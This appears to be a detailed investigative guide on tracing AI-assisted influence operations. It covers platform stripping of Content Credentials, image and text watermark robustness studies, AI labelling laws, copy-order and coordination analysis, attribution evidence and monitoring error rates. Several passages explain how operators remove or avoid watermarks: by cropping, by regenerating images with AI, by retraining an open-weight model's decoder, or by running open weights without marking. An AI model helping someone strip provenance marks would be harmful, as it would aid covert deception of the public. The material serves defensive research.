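For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters made a video in October 2025 with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They checked that it carried Content Credentials, then posted it on eight large platforms. Every platform removed the Content Credentials. Only YouTube warned viewers, in a description they had to click to see.

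Other tests measured whether platforms label AI content, which is a different question, because a platform can read a record, show a label and still remove the record from the file. In an audit in October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms, and the platforms labelled 169 of them. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a second audit from March 2026, with more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) works out from the results which marks each platform seems to read:

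| Platform | AI items labelled, March 2026 | Marks the platform seems to read |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Content Credentials, but not the plain IPTC field for AI content |
| Pinterest | 67% | The plain field, and Content Credentials from OpenAI but not Google |
| YouTube | About 50% | Not the plain field |
| TikTok | About a third | Not the plain field |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | The plain field, but not Content Credentials |

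Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Some of the remaining failures came from incompatible marks. Meta's image generator used the plain field, while OpenAI and Google used different versions of the C2PA standard. The test items came from cooperative companies and nobody had tried to disguise them, so the rates for a covert network's pictures would be lower.

An investigator should save both the file and a copy of the page, including any label on it. If the same picture is on the outlet's own website, that version is also worth downloading because it may still have a record that the social media copy has lost.

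### Invisible watermarks

A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the content itself, so it doesn't disappear when someone deletes the metadata. To watermark a picture, a program changes many pixels slightly so that together they encode a string of bits. A detector reads the bits back, usually with some errors.

A verifier who knows which bits to expect can accept a match if enough of them are right. In a picture without the watermark, each bit is right by chance half the time. The probability that at least *k* of *n* bits are right by chance is

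P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ

where the sum runs from i = k to n, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* bits out of *n*. With 256 bits, 167 correct ones are enough to keep this probability below one in a million. With 16 bits, even a perfect match happens by chance once in 65,536 tries.

Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 25 image watermark configurations on 85 pictures. After ordinary JPEG compression, the best configuration overall, which used PixelSeal, kept 98.8% of its bits, and every picture passed the test for the expected key. But all 256 bits were correct in only 32% of the pictures. This configuration can therefore confirm a suspected origin much more reliably than it can identify an unknown one. An older method, DWT-DCT, kept 51.8% of its bits, about what guessing would give.

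Cropping did more damage. TrustMark and Video Seal, two other well-known methods, fell to chance level when only the middle half of each side (a quarter of the area) was kept. The crop in item D could also remove such a watermark if it was heavy enough.

TrustMark can look for any valid message without knowing which to expect, but this type of detection often produced false alarms. When four copies of each unmarked picture were checked, it found a watermark in at least one copy for 5.9% to 15.3% of pictures, depending on the version. In single checks, the rate was 2.1% to 4.4%. At 2.1%, a day's 18,000 unmarked Pravda pictures would produce nearly 400 false detections. Testing for an expected key avoids most of this problem.

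Watermarks and fingerprints fail on different copies. In a test that applied both to the same altered pictures, at least one succeeded on 69% of copies. Fingerprints identified more of the audio clips, and watermarks identified more of the videos. The audio watermark has only 16 bits, so it can give separate keys to at most 65,536 recordings. Adding a watermark also changed the ISCC fingerprints of 62% of pictures so much that the pictures no longer matched their originals.

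For tracing propaganda, fingerprints have a larger advantage over watermarks than these results suggest. An investigator can compute fingerprints for any archive, but someone has to add a watermark before the picture circulates, so an old news photograph that an operator reuses will rarely carry one.

### Watermarks after AI editing

An operator can use another model to edit a watermarked AI picture. *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing* (Lee and Cho, 2026) tested eight watermarks against five AI editors. These watermarks are patterns in the random noise from which an image generator starts, or in noise reconstructed from an existing picture. The edits followed ordinary instructions, such as replacing an object or changing the style, and did not target the watermark.

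The table gives the share of edited pictures in which the detector still found the watermark. The ranges cover the five editors at the researchers' main settings, and the detectors were set to allow false alarms on about 1% of unmarked pictures. For the last column, the researchers also altered each edited picture, for example by compressing, blurring or brightening it.

| Watermark | After one AI edit | After the edit and a further change |
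|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR, TAG, T2S and GS | 100% | 99% or more |

Most of these watermarks survived one edit. After five successive edits, the detection rate for Tree-Ring fell from 98% to 6%, while five of the methods stayed at 100%. Lee and Cho also measured the gap between the scores of marked and unmarked pictures, as the difference in average scores divided by their typical spread. In the six methods where they could measure this gap usefully, the first edit shrank it to between 56% and 70% of its original size. A detector can therefore have a perfect record on lightly edited pictures and still be close to failing.

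These results are encouraging for watermarks that companies build into their generators, but they do not cover cropping or commercial watermarks such as Google's SynthID. Lee and Cho also cite a proof that regenerating a picture with an AI model can remove watermarks that change the pixels only slightly, so an operator who wants to remove a mark has better tools than the editors tested.

A surviving watermark can also mislead. If someone uses a second model to turn an AI picture of a crowd into one of soldiers, the detector may still report the first model's watermark. That watermark identifies a generator that contributed to the picture, but thousands of unconnected people may have used the same generator.

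Pooling many pictures from one account makes watermark detection more reliable. In *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026), a generator made 32 candidates for each request, and a secret key determined which one was returned. A marked picture scored higher than an unmarked one 92% of the time, rising to 100% when scores were averaged over ten pictures. Pooling could work on a network that publishes many AI pictures, provided most of them come from the same marked generator and the key holder cooperates.

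In practice investigators depend on each company's own detector, and a negative result from one does not rule out any other company's generator. The European Broadcasting Union's overview, EBU (2026), describes public detectors from Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok. Google's failed to recognise a Google AI image that had been photographed on a screen, and Reuters found that Meta's missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from thirteen companies for Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven companies appeared to have none, and only one of the others had a detector that recognised all of that company's test images.

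### Text after translation and rewriting

File metadata is lost when an article is copied and translated. A translation program receives only the words, so even if the Russian post had come from a document with an author field, item B would not contain that field.

A text watermark is in the choice of words, so it survives copying. Where several words would fit equally well, Anthropic's version picks one using a secret key and the few preceding words. Someone with the key can then check whether the word choices in a text match it more often than chance would explain. Claude's watermark is a form of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind also uses in Gemini.

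The watermark contains no information about the user, so finding it on two websites would not link them to the same user. It is weak in short texts and in passages where only one next word is correct, which is often the case in news posts full of names, places and figures.

Rewriting quickly weakens a watermark's signal. Suppose a simplified detector runs checks that each depend on a word and the four before it. In unmarked text, half the checks match the key by chance, and in marked text 70% do. As with shingles, an editor who keeps 80% of the words leaves about a third of the five-word runs intact. The phi4 rewrites of news articles typically left only about 8%.

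| Text that began with a watermark | Checks expected to agree | Chance that an unmarked text does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 150 words, unchanged | 102 of 146 | About 1 in a million |
| 150 words, 80% of words kept | 83 of 146 | About 1 in 17 |
| 1,000 words, 80% of words kept | 563 of 996 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,000 words, rewritten as heavily as by phi4 | 513 of 996 | About 1 in 6 |

The 70% is an assumption, and real detectors use more sophisticated scoring, but the pattern should hold. Light editing leaves the watermark detectable in a long article but may erase it from a short post. A full rewrite by a model that doesn't watermark its output removes nearly all of it. Anthropic likewise expects its watermark to survive light editing but not the replacement of every word.

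Translation replaces every word, so it destroys the original's watermark, and it may add a new one. If Claude produces the translation, the Spanish text carries Claude's watermark even if a person wrote the Russian original, so a positive result on item B would not show that a model invented the story. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that the watermark may be unreliable in certain older Claude models if the user changes the settings that control how randomly they choose words.

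### Laws on marking AI content

The EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to systems already on the market since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026).

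Whoever publishes the content has a separate duty to disclose deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission notes an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A covert outlet with an invented editorial team could claim this exception, and an outsider would find the claim hard to disprove.

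According to another law firm's summary, Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Commission's July 2026 guidelines also exempt AI translations and standard editing from the marking duty. If so, a company whose system produced item B would not have to mark it, although some providers, such as Anthropic, mark translations anyway.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. It calls for providers to use digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, with fingerprinting or logging as an option (IPTC, 2026). Signatories also promise not to deliberately remove existing marks when their systems process a file. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission's (2026) list includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

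California's AI Transparency Act, also in force since 2 August 2026, requires large providers of generative AI to offer a public detector. China's labelling measures have required AI services to put marks in file metadata since September 2025. Indicator also lists India, South Korea and Vietnam among the places that have approved or are about to apply rules on AI labels.

### Why operators can avoid marking

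These laws rely on companies that run AI services, but an operator can download an *open-weight model*, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and run it privately. CopyCop's operators reportedly do this with modified versions of Llama 3. The model's parameters determine how likely each next word is, and separate software chooses the word. A watermark like Claude's is added when the software makes that choice, so an operator who runs the model with ordinary software produces unmarked text. Signed metadata also comes from software outside the model, and an operator can leave it out.

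Developers of image models can train a watermark into the model's parameters. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe one method, Stable Signature, which retrains the part of the model that produces the final picture. An operator with a copy of the model can retrain or replace that part to remove the watermark. Developers also cannot add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded.

The law also leaves a gap. The marking duty covers systems released under open-source licences, but it falls on the provider of a complete system. Developers who release only a model are encouraged to build in marking, according to the law firm William Fry. In April 2026 WITNESS (2026) listed the draft code's rules for open-weight models among the parts that needed strengthening. Even a strict rule would have little direct effect on a covert operator outside the EU who has no reason to obey it.

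Provenance records and watermarks will mostly catch operators who use commercial services and don't remove these marks before publishing. Some operators will be that careless, just as CopyCop published articles with the instructions to its model still in them. Checking every file takes little effort and may turn up valuable evidence, but most checks on a careful network will probably find nothing.

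## Working out who copied whom, and whether outlets are coordinated

Copying usually removes metadata and watermarks, so investigators mostly rely on publication times and traces of the original left in the copy to work out who copied whom. After doing this for many stories, they can test whether two outlets are coordinated and look for evidence of who runs them.

### Finding the earliest reliable date

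An outlet can print any date on its pages, so it is safer to work out the interval in which an item was published. If a crawler visits the Spanish portal every hour and finds item B at 10:00 but not at 09:00, the portal published it between those times. An outside archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, gives a latest possible date, because a page saved at noon existed by noon. It seldom gives an earliest date, since archives visit most pages rarely. If the intervals for two items overlap, they don't show which item came first.

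Telegram's servers set the time of each post, so the owner of the Russian channel could not have backdated item A. But owners can edit their posts, and an edited post keeps its original time. To show that item A already blamed sanctions at 09:10 on Monday, the investigator needs a copy that someone saved that day.

WordPress numbers posts in the order they are created, so a post's number can expose a false date. Suppose the second news site had dated item C Monday 08:00 to make it look older than the Telegram post. If C is number 5,210, and the twenty articles numbered just below it carry times up to 14:50 on Monday, an editor almost certainly created C after 14:50.

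Heppell and colleagues used this check on Reliable Recent News and War on Fakes, the two sites linked to Doppelganger. They sorted the articles by printed date and looked for any with a higher number than the articles that followed it.

| Language | Articles with a date that was too early | Average shift | Longest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 39.4% | 8 days | 34 days |
| Spanish | 11.5% | 9 days | 136 days |
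| German | 11.1% | 7 days | 104 days |
| French | 10.2% | 9 days | 109 days |
| Chinese | 8.4% | 15 days | 136 days |
| Italian | 6.9% | 4 days | 26 days |
| English | 0.2% | 1 day | 2 days |

These shares add up to about 1,330 of the 14,053 language versions. In the two most extreme cases, the operators published Spanish and Chinese translations of an English article 136 days after the original. Heppell and colleagues suspect that the operators had limited resources, translated older articles only when a campaign needed them, and changed the dates to make the translations look timely. The few English cases probably have an innocent cause. When an editor schedules an article for a later day, the articles created after it look backdated.

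An investigator who trusted the printed dates would think that the sites published most articles in several languages at once. They might also mistake a backdated translation for the source of an independent article that had appeared before it.

### Traces of the original

Dates can show that one item came first, but not that the later one derives from it. To show derivation, the investigator needs something in the later item that is hard to explain without the earlier one.

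| Trace | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A mistranslation that makes sense only in another language, such as "column" for the minister Colonna | The text passed through that language | That language may have been an intermediate step |
| Words left untranslated | The writer worked from a text in that language | The words may belong to a quotation or a name |
| A picture or link that still points to another outlet's server | The copier took it from that outlet's page | The text may have come from somewhere else |
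| A shared mistake, such as 340 workers instead of 304 | Both versions descend from one that contained the mistake | It does not show which of the two is older |
| A passage missing from one version | The shorter version is not the source of the longer one | The writer of the longer one may have found the passage elsewhere |

Heppell and colleagues found Cyrillic characters in 178 articles. Forty of these still contained a Russian sentence, with or without its translation. In 92 others, a Cyrillic letter had replaced the Latin one that looks the same, including eleven times in the name of the German politician Robert Habeck. Two Arabic articles contained the Russian phrases for "the translation is too long" and "save translation", probably copied from a translation tool's interface.

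The leftover sentences occurred in every language, and Heppell and colleagues suggest that the operators wrote all the articles in Russian first. The evidence is strong for the 40 articles but weaker for the rest, since those 40 are only 0.3% of the collection. War on Fakes also has a separate Russian-language site, which the study did not analyse and which might contain some of the originals.

### When the earliest version is a decoy

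Some operators first release a story somewhere that hides its origin. VIGINUM analysed 77 operations by Storm-1516, the Russian operation that uses the CopyCop sites, up to March 2025. In a typical one, a throwaway account or a paid influencer posts a video, often with an actor playing a whistleblower. The operators then place an article about the video in a foreign news outlet. VIGINUM calls this step laundering and confirmed it in at least half of the operations. CopyCop sites and pro-Russian accounts then repeat the story and cite the foreign outlet as their source.

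In one case, the operators spread a false claim that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. VIGINUM found the earliest version on Tuko, a Kenyan news site, in an article marked as sponsored. The news site The South African later acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it about €620 to publish an article on the claim. The "sponsored" label, the payment and the accounts that spread the story pointed to Russia, although the earliest date alone would have suggested Kenya. Outlets often delete such articles after fact-checkers expose them, so investigators should archive every version before they contact anyone.

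### Inferring links from thousands of stories

No one can examine every story this closely, so some researchers infer links between outlets from publication times alone. The best-known program for this is NETINF. It takes a large number of stories, each with a list of the sites that published it and when. It then looks for a small set of links that best explains the order of publication. It assumes that each site got a story from exactly one other site, and that copying is more likely when the delay between two sites is short.

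A simplified version with three invented stories shows how it works:

| Story | Telegram channel | Spanish portal | Second news site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| 2 | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 |
| 3 | Day 0 | Did not publish | Day 1 |

Say that a link earns five points for each story it explains, minus one for each day of delay. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. A link from the channel to the second site earns 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 points. Links from the channel to the portal and from the portal to the second site would earn 8 each. The program adds the best one, from the channel to the second site.
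2. It recalculates the rest. The link from the channel to the portal is still worth 8 points, so the program adds it.
3. The link from the portal to the second site is now worth only 2 points. The program already has a source for the second site in stories 1 and 2, and the new link would merely shorten the delay by a day in each.
4. All three links together would earn 20 points. If the rule is to stop at 90% of the total, the program stops after two links, with 18 points.

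The result leaves out the link from the portal to the second site, even if the second site reprinted the portal's articles in stories 1 and 2. If the collection didn't include the Telegram channel, the program would link the portal to the second site and treat the portal as the origin of the first two stories. It would do this even if the two sites had each translated the channel's posts without reading each other.

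*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) applied NETINF to 4,076 English-language news sites, which the researchers sorted into reliable, mixed and unreliable using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They collected 29 million articles between January 2022 and July 2023 and grouped their passages into 146,212 stories. NETINF then added 37,670 links before the gain from adding more levelled off.

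According to the inferred links, reliable sites took 60% of their copied articles from other reliable sites and only 10% from unreliable ones. Among articles hostile to Ukraine, however, reliable sites took 53% from unreliable ones, and the most influential sources were RT, Sputnik and News-Front, another Russian propaganda site.

### How far to trust the inferred links

Hanley and colleagues checked a sample of 30 story groups by hand and found that 99.3% of the passages belonged in their groups. This does not show whether the inferred links are real. The best evidence for the links is a cluster of 338 sites with names like southindynews.com, which posed as local newspapers and largely repeated the same text. Registration records showed that all 338 had used the same registrar, and the researchers identified a single owner, Metric Media. NETINF had therefore helped find a real network without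 using ownership information.

But the same analysis produced a larger cluster of 885 mainstream and tabloid sites, whose top stories were about the Kardashian family. Those sites have many different owners and simply cover the same subjects. Investigators can therefore use a cluster to decide where to look, but the registration records and repeated text set the Metric Media sites apart.

Other results also call for caution:

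- The average delay between a site and its inferred source was 38.4 days. News outlets that copy one another usually do so within hours, so many links probably connect sites that wrote about the same long-running subject weeks apart.
- The researchers used publication dates, which cannot order articles from the same day.
- In the analysis of anti-vaccine articles, the reliable site most influenced by others was sciencebasedmedicine.org, which often quotes anti-vaccine claims in order to rebut them.
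- Yahoo, the most common reliable source in the full collection, mainly republishes other outlets' articles, so some of its influence belongs to agencies and newspapers such as Reuters.

The collection also lacks Telegram channels and sites in other languages. Hanley and colleagues note that a Russian-language site might do more to spread pro-Russian propaganda than any site they tracked.

### Testing whether two outlets are coordinated

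A direct comparison between two suspect outlets can be more convincing than a map of thousands. Suppose that an investigator has 90 days of articles from the Spanish portal and the second news site of the fertiliser example, and wants to know whether they coordinate:

1. Remove articles that have an innocent reason to match, such as agency copy, press releases and texts shared under a declared partnership.
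2. Keep only uncommon items, for example those that at most five of 500 outlets in a general news archive also published.
3. Count the items that both outlets published, and how many of these they published within an hour of each other.
4. Repeat the count for 200 pairs of outlets with no known connection. They should match the suspects in language, country, subjects and number of articles a day.

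With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Items that both outlets published | The two suspects | Median of the 200 pairs | Highest of the 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 310 | 280 | 520 |
| After removing agency copy and the like | 70 | 14 | 52 |
| Uncommon items only | 46 | 6 | 21 |
| Uncommon items published within an hour | 31 | 1 | 7 |

The first row shows nothing unusual, because most of the shared articles came from news agencies. The last row is unusual, since none of the ordinary pairs came close to 31. If the suspects were an ordinary pair, they would have a 1 in 201 chance, or 0.5%, of ranking first among all 201 pairs.

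That figure is only valid if the investigator picked the pair beforehand. Forty suspect outlets form 780 pairs, and about four of those would reach this level by chance. An investigator who searches all the pairs should use several thousand comparison pairs, or retest the most suspicious pairs on articles from the following 90 days.

The close matches could also arise because both outlets publish most of their articles at nine in the morning. To check this, a program can shuffle the second site's publication times among its articles from the same day and count the close matches again. If a thousand shuffles give an average of 6 matches within an hour and never more than 14, the outlets' daily routines do not explain the 31 observed matches.

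The investigator can then check which site published first in each of the 31 matches. If the portal was always first, the second site may run software that copies it, perhaps without the portal's knowledge. If each site was first about half the time, a shared supplier is more likely. Heppell and colleagues found 25 identical articles on Reliable Recent News and War on Fakes, and neither site was consistently first, which fits a shared supplier, although 25 is a small sample.

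An operator can try to defeat the test by having a language model reword each version and by adding random delays. Comparing names and figures instead of wording helps catch the reworded copies. To catch delayed copies, the investigator can widen the time window from an hour to a day, but more ordinary pairs will then match too. They should choose the window before looking at the results, because trying many windows will eventually make any pair look suspicious.

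### Evidence from outside the articles

Coordinated publishing can come from a shared supplier, so investigators also look for other evidence of a common operator:

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | A fake French news site shared an internet address with at least eleven others that VIGINUM links to CopyCop's administrator | Hosting companies put unrelated customers on one address |
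| Domain registration | Someone registered ensemble-24.fr, a fake campaign site for the French governing coalition, ten days after the president called an election | Registrars have many customers, and some hide their names |
| Advertising and analytics codes | The AdSense number on early PAPERWALL sites was also on Haimai's own website | A web designer may reuse a template with the code still in it |
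| Bylines (authors' names) | One invented author wrote for several publications | Real freelancers also write for several publications |
| Leaked or seized documents | US prosecutors published planning papers from the Social Design Agency in September 2024, when they seized 32 Doppelganger domains | A contractor may exaggerate its work to please a client |
| Sanctions records | The EU listed TigerWeb's founder | The published reasons may omit the evidence |
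| AI providers' account data | One set of ChatGPT accounts wrote for two Iranian operations | Outsiders cannot inspect the accounts |

A shared trace is stronger evidence of a common operator when unrelated sites rarely share it. Suppose the odds are 1 to 1,000 that two suspicious sites have the same operator. If 60% of site pairs with a common operator use the same hosting company, and 2% of unrelated pairs do, then shared hosting multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.02, or 30, but the chance of a common operator is still only about 3%. If 30% of pairs with a common operator share an analytics code, but only 1 in 10,000 unrelated pairs do, a shared code multiplies the odds by another 3,000, which raises the chance to about 99%.

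The multiplication is valid only if the traces are independent. Many people buy hosting and a domain name from one company in a single order, so a shared host and a shared registrar should count as little more than one trace.

The site ensemble-24.fr used the same two internet addresses as another fake news site, berliner-wochenzeitung.de, and investigations by Microsoft and Recorded Future supported the link to CopyCop. VIGINUM therefore had high confidence that CopyCop's operators had registered ensemble-24.fr.

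### What an AI company can see

An operator who uses a commercial chatbot leaves a record of prompts and drafts with the company that runs it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation that OpenAI calls Bogus Bylines. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dated between July 2025 and October 2026. Most were small or midsize outlets, but one had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

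The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write the pitches to editors and draft internal reports. Their prompts were mostly in Persian, and they used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI concluded that the accounts came from Iran but did not identify the people or organisation behind them, or the outlets that published the articles. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) names one of the seven journalists as Ervin B. Hoskins, whose columns appeared in a small Florida newspaper, on the American site Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor.

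The methods in the earlier sections would have worked poorly on this operation because the outlets had no common operator, and their editors apparently took the writers for real freelancers. A coordination test might have wrongly flagged some of these publications as working together. Without OpenAI's data, an investigator would have to start from the group of author names. Authors would justify a closer look if they have no history outside these articles and their photographs turn up elsewhere or look generated.

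Account data can also connect operations that looked separate. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) reports that the company banned five accounts whose texts had appeared on websites or social media accounts linked to two known Iranian operations, the International Union of Virtual Media and Storm-2035. The same people may have worked for both operations, or both may have bought texts from one supplier.

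Such findings are more convincing when other companies can check them against their own records. OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) links a set of banned accounts to five websites, more than a dozen fake personas on X and one Instagram account. Microsoft had already identified some of the websites, and Meta confirmed the Instagram account's Iranian connection after OpenAI shared its data. For Bogus Bylines, the public must rely on OpenAI's account of the prompts, though anyone can look up articles published under the false names. The method also works only when the operator uses a company's service, so it would reveal nothing about CopyCop's privately run Llama models.

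OpenAI's report also covers a Russian operation in Latin America that ran a sham research centre and hired local people to carry out studies. OpenAI found evidence linking the operation to an organisation that is reportedly the successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, but it did not formally attribute the campaign. It believes the local employees did not know whom they worked for, so an employee's sincere denial is weak evidence that an outlet is independent.

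### Grading confidence in an attribution

Evidence of this kind seldom settles every question at once, so careful reports state how sure they are of each finding. VIGINUM's report on Storm-1516 uses different wording for different claims:

| Claim | How sure VIGINUM is | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer living in Russia, is involved through CopyCop | Established | CopyCop sites or accounts were the first to publish in at least 18 operations, and CopyCop's operators registered at least seven domains for single operations |
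| Foreign news outlets received payment for laundering stories | High confidence | At least seven articles carried labels such as "sponsored", and one outlet acknowledged payment |
| The people and outlets that first posted some videos received payment | Probable | The owner of one X account admitted receiving $100, and one article carried the "sponsored" label |
| Other Russian networks and media repeated the stories on instruction | Plausible in some cases, but mostly opportunistic | They published the stories after others had already spread them |
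| A Russian intelligence service coordinates the operation | Possible | Public accusations against a man who may be a military intelligence officer, and further information about him |

The fourth row covers the Pravda network, which VIGINUM calls Portal Kombat. It repeated Storm-1516 stories, but it republishes so much Russian material that this does not show the two share an operator. VIGINUM was also cautious about who ran the Pravda sites. Its first report, in February 2024, did not name an operator, and a second report that month named TigerWeb.

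Governments often make stronger claims than their analysts do. The French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025), issued the same day as VIGINUM's report, states that Russia created Storm-1516. VIGINUM's summary refers only to "a potential officer" of a Russian military intelligence unit. The ministry may have had secret intelligence, or it may have made a political judgement that VIGINUM left to others. War on the Rocks describes a gradual shift in France towards publicly naming those responsible. Anyone citing an attribution should therefore specify whether it comes from the technical report or the political statement.

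VIGINUM also developed the *information manipulation set*, a unit of analysis that it agreed with the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. EU DisinfoLab defines it as a set of behaviours, tools and tactics that are likely linked to the same actor. Analysts can therefore group incidents before they know who the actor is, and they work at three levels:

| Level | What analysts examine | In the fertiliser example |
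|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Single incidents | Items A to D and the order of copying |
| Operational | Narratives and infrastructure | Other stories that the same sites shared, and their hosting |
| Strategic | The actor and its intent | Who pays for the sites, and why |

EU DisinfoLab's working group identified five Russian operations that target European audiences: Doppelganger, Media Brands/RRN, Undercut, Storm-1516 and Overload. The framework is partly meant to stop several organisations from reporting the same operation under different names, which makes the threat look larger than it is. Microsoft, for example, now calls Storm-1516 Neva Flood. In its third report on foreign information manipulation, the EEAS infers each outlet's role in a wider network from mirrored content, automatic translations and republished articles.

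### Attributions that others questioned or revised

Analysts have changed how they divide up some operations. VIGINUM's 2025 report treats Doppelganger and Reliable Recent News as one operation, "RRN/Doppelgänger", while the 2026 framework treats them as separate sets run by the same contractor. Older reports that count them as one may still be right about who was responsible, but their figures may not be comparable with newer ones.

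The company Logically named a Russian journalist as the operator of War on Fakes because his name, email address and phone number were on the website. Heppell and colleagues point out that Logically did not explain exactly how it found these details. Logically also did not try to connect the journalist with Reliable Recent News or Doppelganger, so its finding should not be extended to either.

Shared infrastructure can also mislead investigators. VIGINUM found that several Russian operations now use the CopyCop sites, so a story's appearance there does not identify the operation that produced it. An investigator who treated the sites as one operation's property would attribute too much to that operation.

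Operators also spread false attributions. In March 2024, Storm-1516 published a story claiming that the US State Department ran Doppelganger with help from exiled Russian opposition figures. Readers can check such a claim against the evidence only if investigators publish the archived pages, registration records and comparisons behind their own conclusions.

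## Monitoring an AI-assisted network: error rates, reach and its effect on chatbots

An attribution describes a network at one moment, but the operators usually keep publishing. The Pravda network still produces about 18,000 articles a day, and Nelly P. notes that neither exposure nor sanctions stopped it. Analysts who follow such a network for years need a fixed routine, and they have to keep measuring its errors because an operator can switch to a new translation system or language model at any time. Software that worked well in March may miss half of the copies in April.

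### Measuring errors every month

Each day, software collects new articles from a list of outlets, compares them with one another and with a general news archive, and removes matches that come from agency copy or press releases. It sends the analysts an *alert* for every match that remains. Once a month the analysts check the software:

1. They draw 100 alerts at random in each language. Two people label each one as a copy or a mistake, which gives the precision.
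2. They plant known copies among the incoming articles and count how many the software finds, which gives the recall.
3. They adjust the threshold for any language in which the results have become worse.
4. They review outlets that have turned up in many correct alerts and decide whether to add them to the list.

The two labellers should work separately and without seeing the similarity scores. The AI assistant that drafted labels for Metales and colleagues saw the scores, which may have biased its answers towards the program's.

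Analysts have to plant copies because missed ones are too rare to find by sampling. Suppose the software compared 100,000 pairs without raising an alert, and analysts check 300 of them and find no copies. If 1% of the pairs were copies, a sample of 300 would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so the software could still have missed 1,000. Analysts can make the planted copies by trimming, translating and rewording recent articles with several current models. Results from a single model would be misleading, since the test based on names and figures caught 91% of phi4's rewrites but only 81% of Llama 3.2's.

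Analysts should also keep the languages separate. With invented numbers, one month might look like this:

| Language | Alerts | Correct, from the sample | Planted copies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2,000 | 95% | 90% |
| French | 500 | 88% | 82% |
| Armenian | 200 | 60% | 55% |

Overall, 91% of the alerts are correct, but 40% of the Armenian ones are wrong. The number of real copies is roughly the number of alerts times the precision, divided by the recall. For Armenian this gives 200 × 0.60 / 0.55, or 218. The count of 200 alerts is close to that only because the 80 false alerts nearly offset the 98 missed copies. Monthly totals would therefore look accurate even though a list of the outlets behind the alerts would include many innocent ones.

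A sample of 100 alerts gives only a rough estimate of precision. If 88 out of 100 French alerts are correct, the true precision probably lies between 80% and 93%, so a drop to 84 the next month may be due to chance. Larger samples take longer to check. Even with 100 alerts in each of ten languages, two people who each spend two minutes on every alert need about 67 working hours in total.

Adding an outlet to the list affects every later result. If analysts add an ordinary newspaper by mistake, the software will start to treat other papers that share its articles as suspects. A link to a known propaganda site is not enough reason to add an outlet. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) examined English-language sites that link to Pravda articles and notes that some do so to refute the content. ISD argues that even these links extend the network's reach, which may be true, but they don't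 make the sites part of the network.

### How errors add up along a chain

In the fertiliser example, the analysts want to show that item D, the French rewrite, descends from item A, the Telegram post. They need three links:

| Link | Method | Chance of finding the link |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Search for translations | 90% (assumed) |
| B to C | Shared wording | 92%, as for lightly edited English reprints |
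| C to D | Names and figures, after translation | 91%, as for plain English rewrites |

If the errors are independent, the software finds all three links in 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.91, or 75%, of such cases. If the operator tells the model to add invented details, the last rate drops from 91% to 74%, and the software finds all three links in only 61% of cases. Likewise, if each declared link has a 95% chance of being real, a chain of three has an 86% chance of being entirely correct.

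A missed link would also make D look like an independent French report that confirms the Spanish ones. The analysts can guard against this by comparing D with A and B as well as with C, but this helps less than multiplying the probabilities of a miss suggests, because misses cluster. Metales and colleagues tested ten plain rewrites of each of 20 articles. If the misses had been spread at random, 46% of these groups of ten would have contained at least one, but only 15% did.

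Widely covered stories are more likely to produce false links. The test based on names and figures wrongly flagged 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports. If 50 local newspapers each write their own report on the fertiliser plant, as the publisher of item E did, the chance that the software wrongly links at least one of them to the Telegram post is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

### Before naming an outlet

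Even a low false-alarm rate will affect many outlets over time. Suppose a system watches 500 ordinary news sites and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm every month. After a year, about 57 of them will have had at least one. If analysts review only sites with alarms in three or more months, random false alarms alone should leave them none to review. But false alarms are not spread at random, and a small newspaper that prints a lot of uncredited agency copy could cause one every month.

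People should review each case before they publish a name. The reviewers need to read the matched articles, look for a licence, a common owner or a press release, and run the coordination test on articles from a new period. They should also archive the outlet's pages before asking it for an explanation. If they do publish, they should include the evidence and a way to demand a correction. They should also specify what the outlet did, because running a covert site, accepting money for an article and printing a freelancer's column in good faith are very different.

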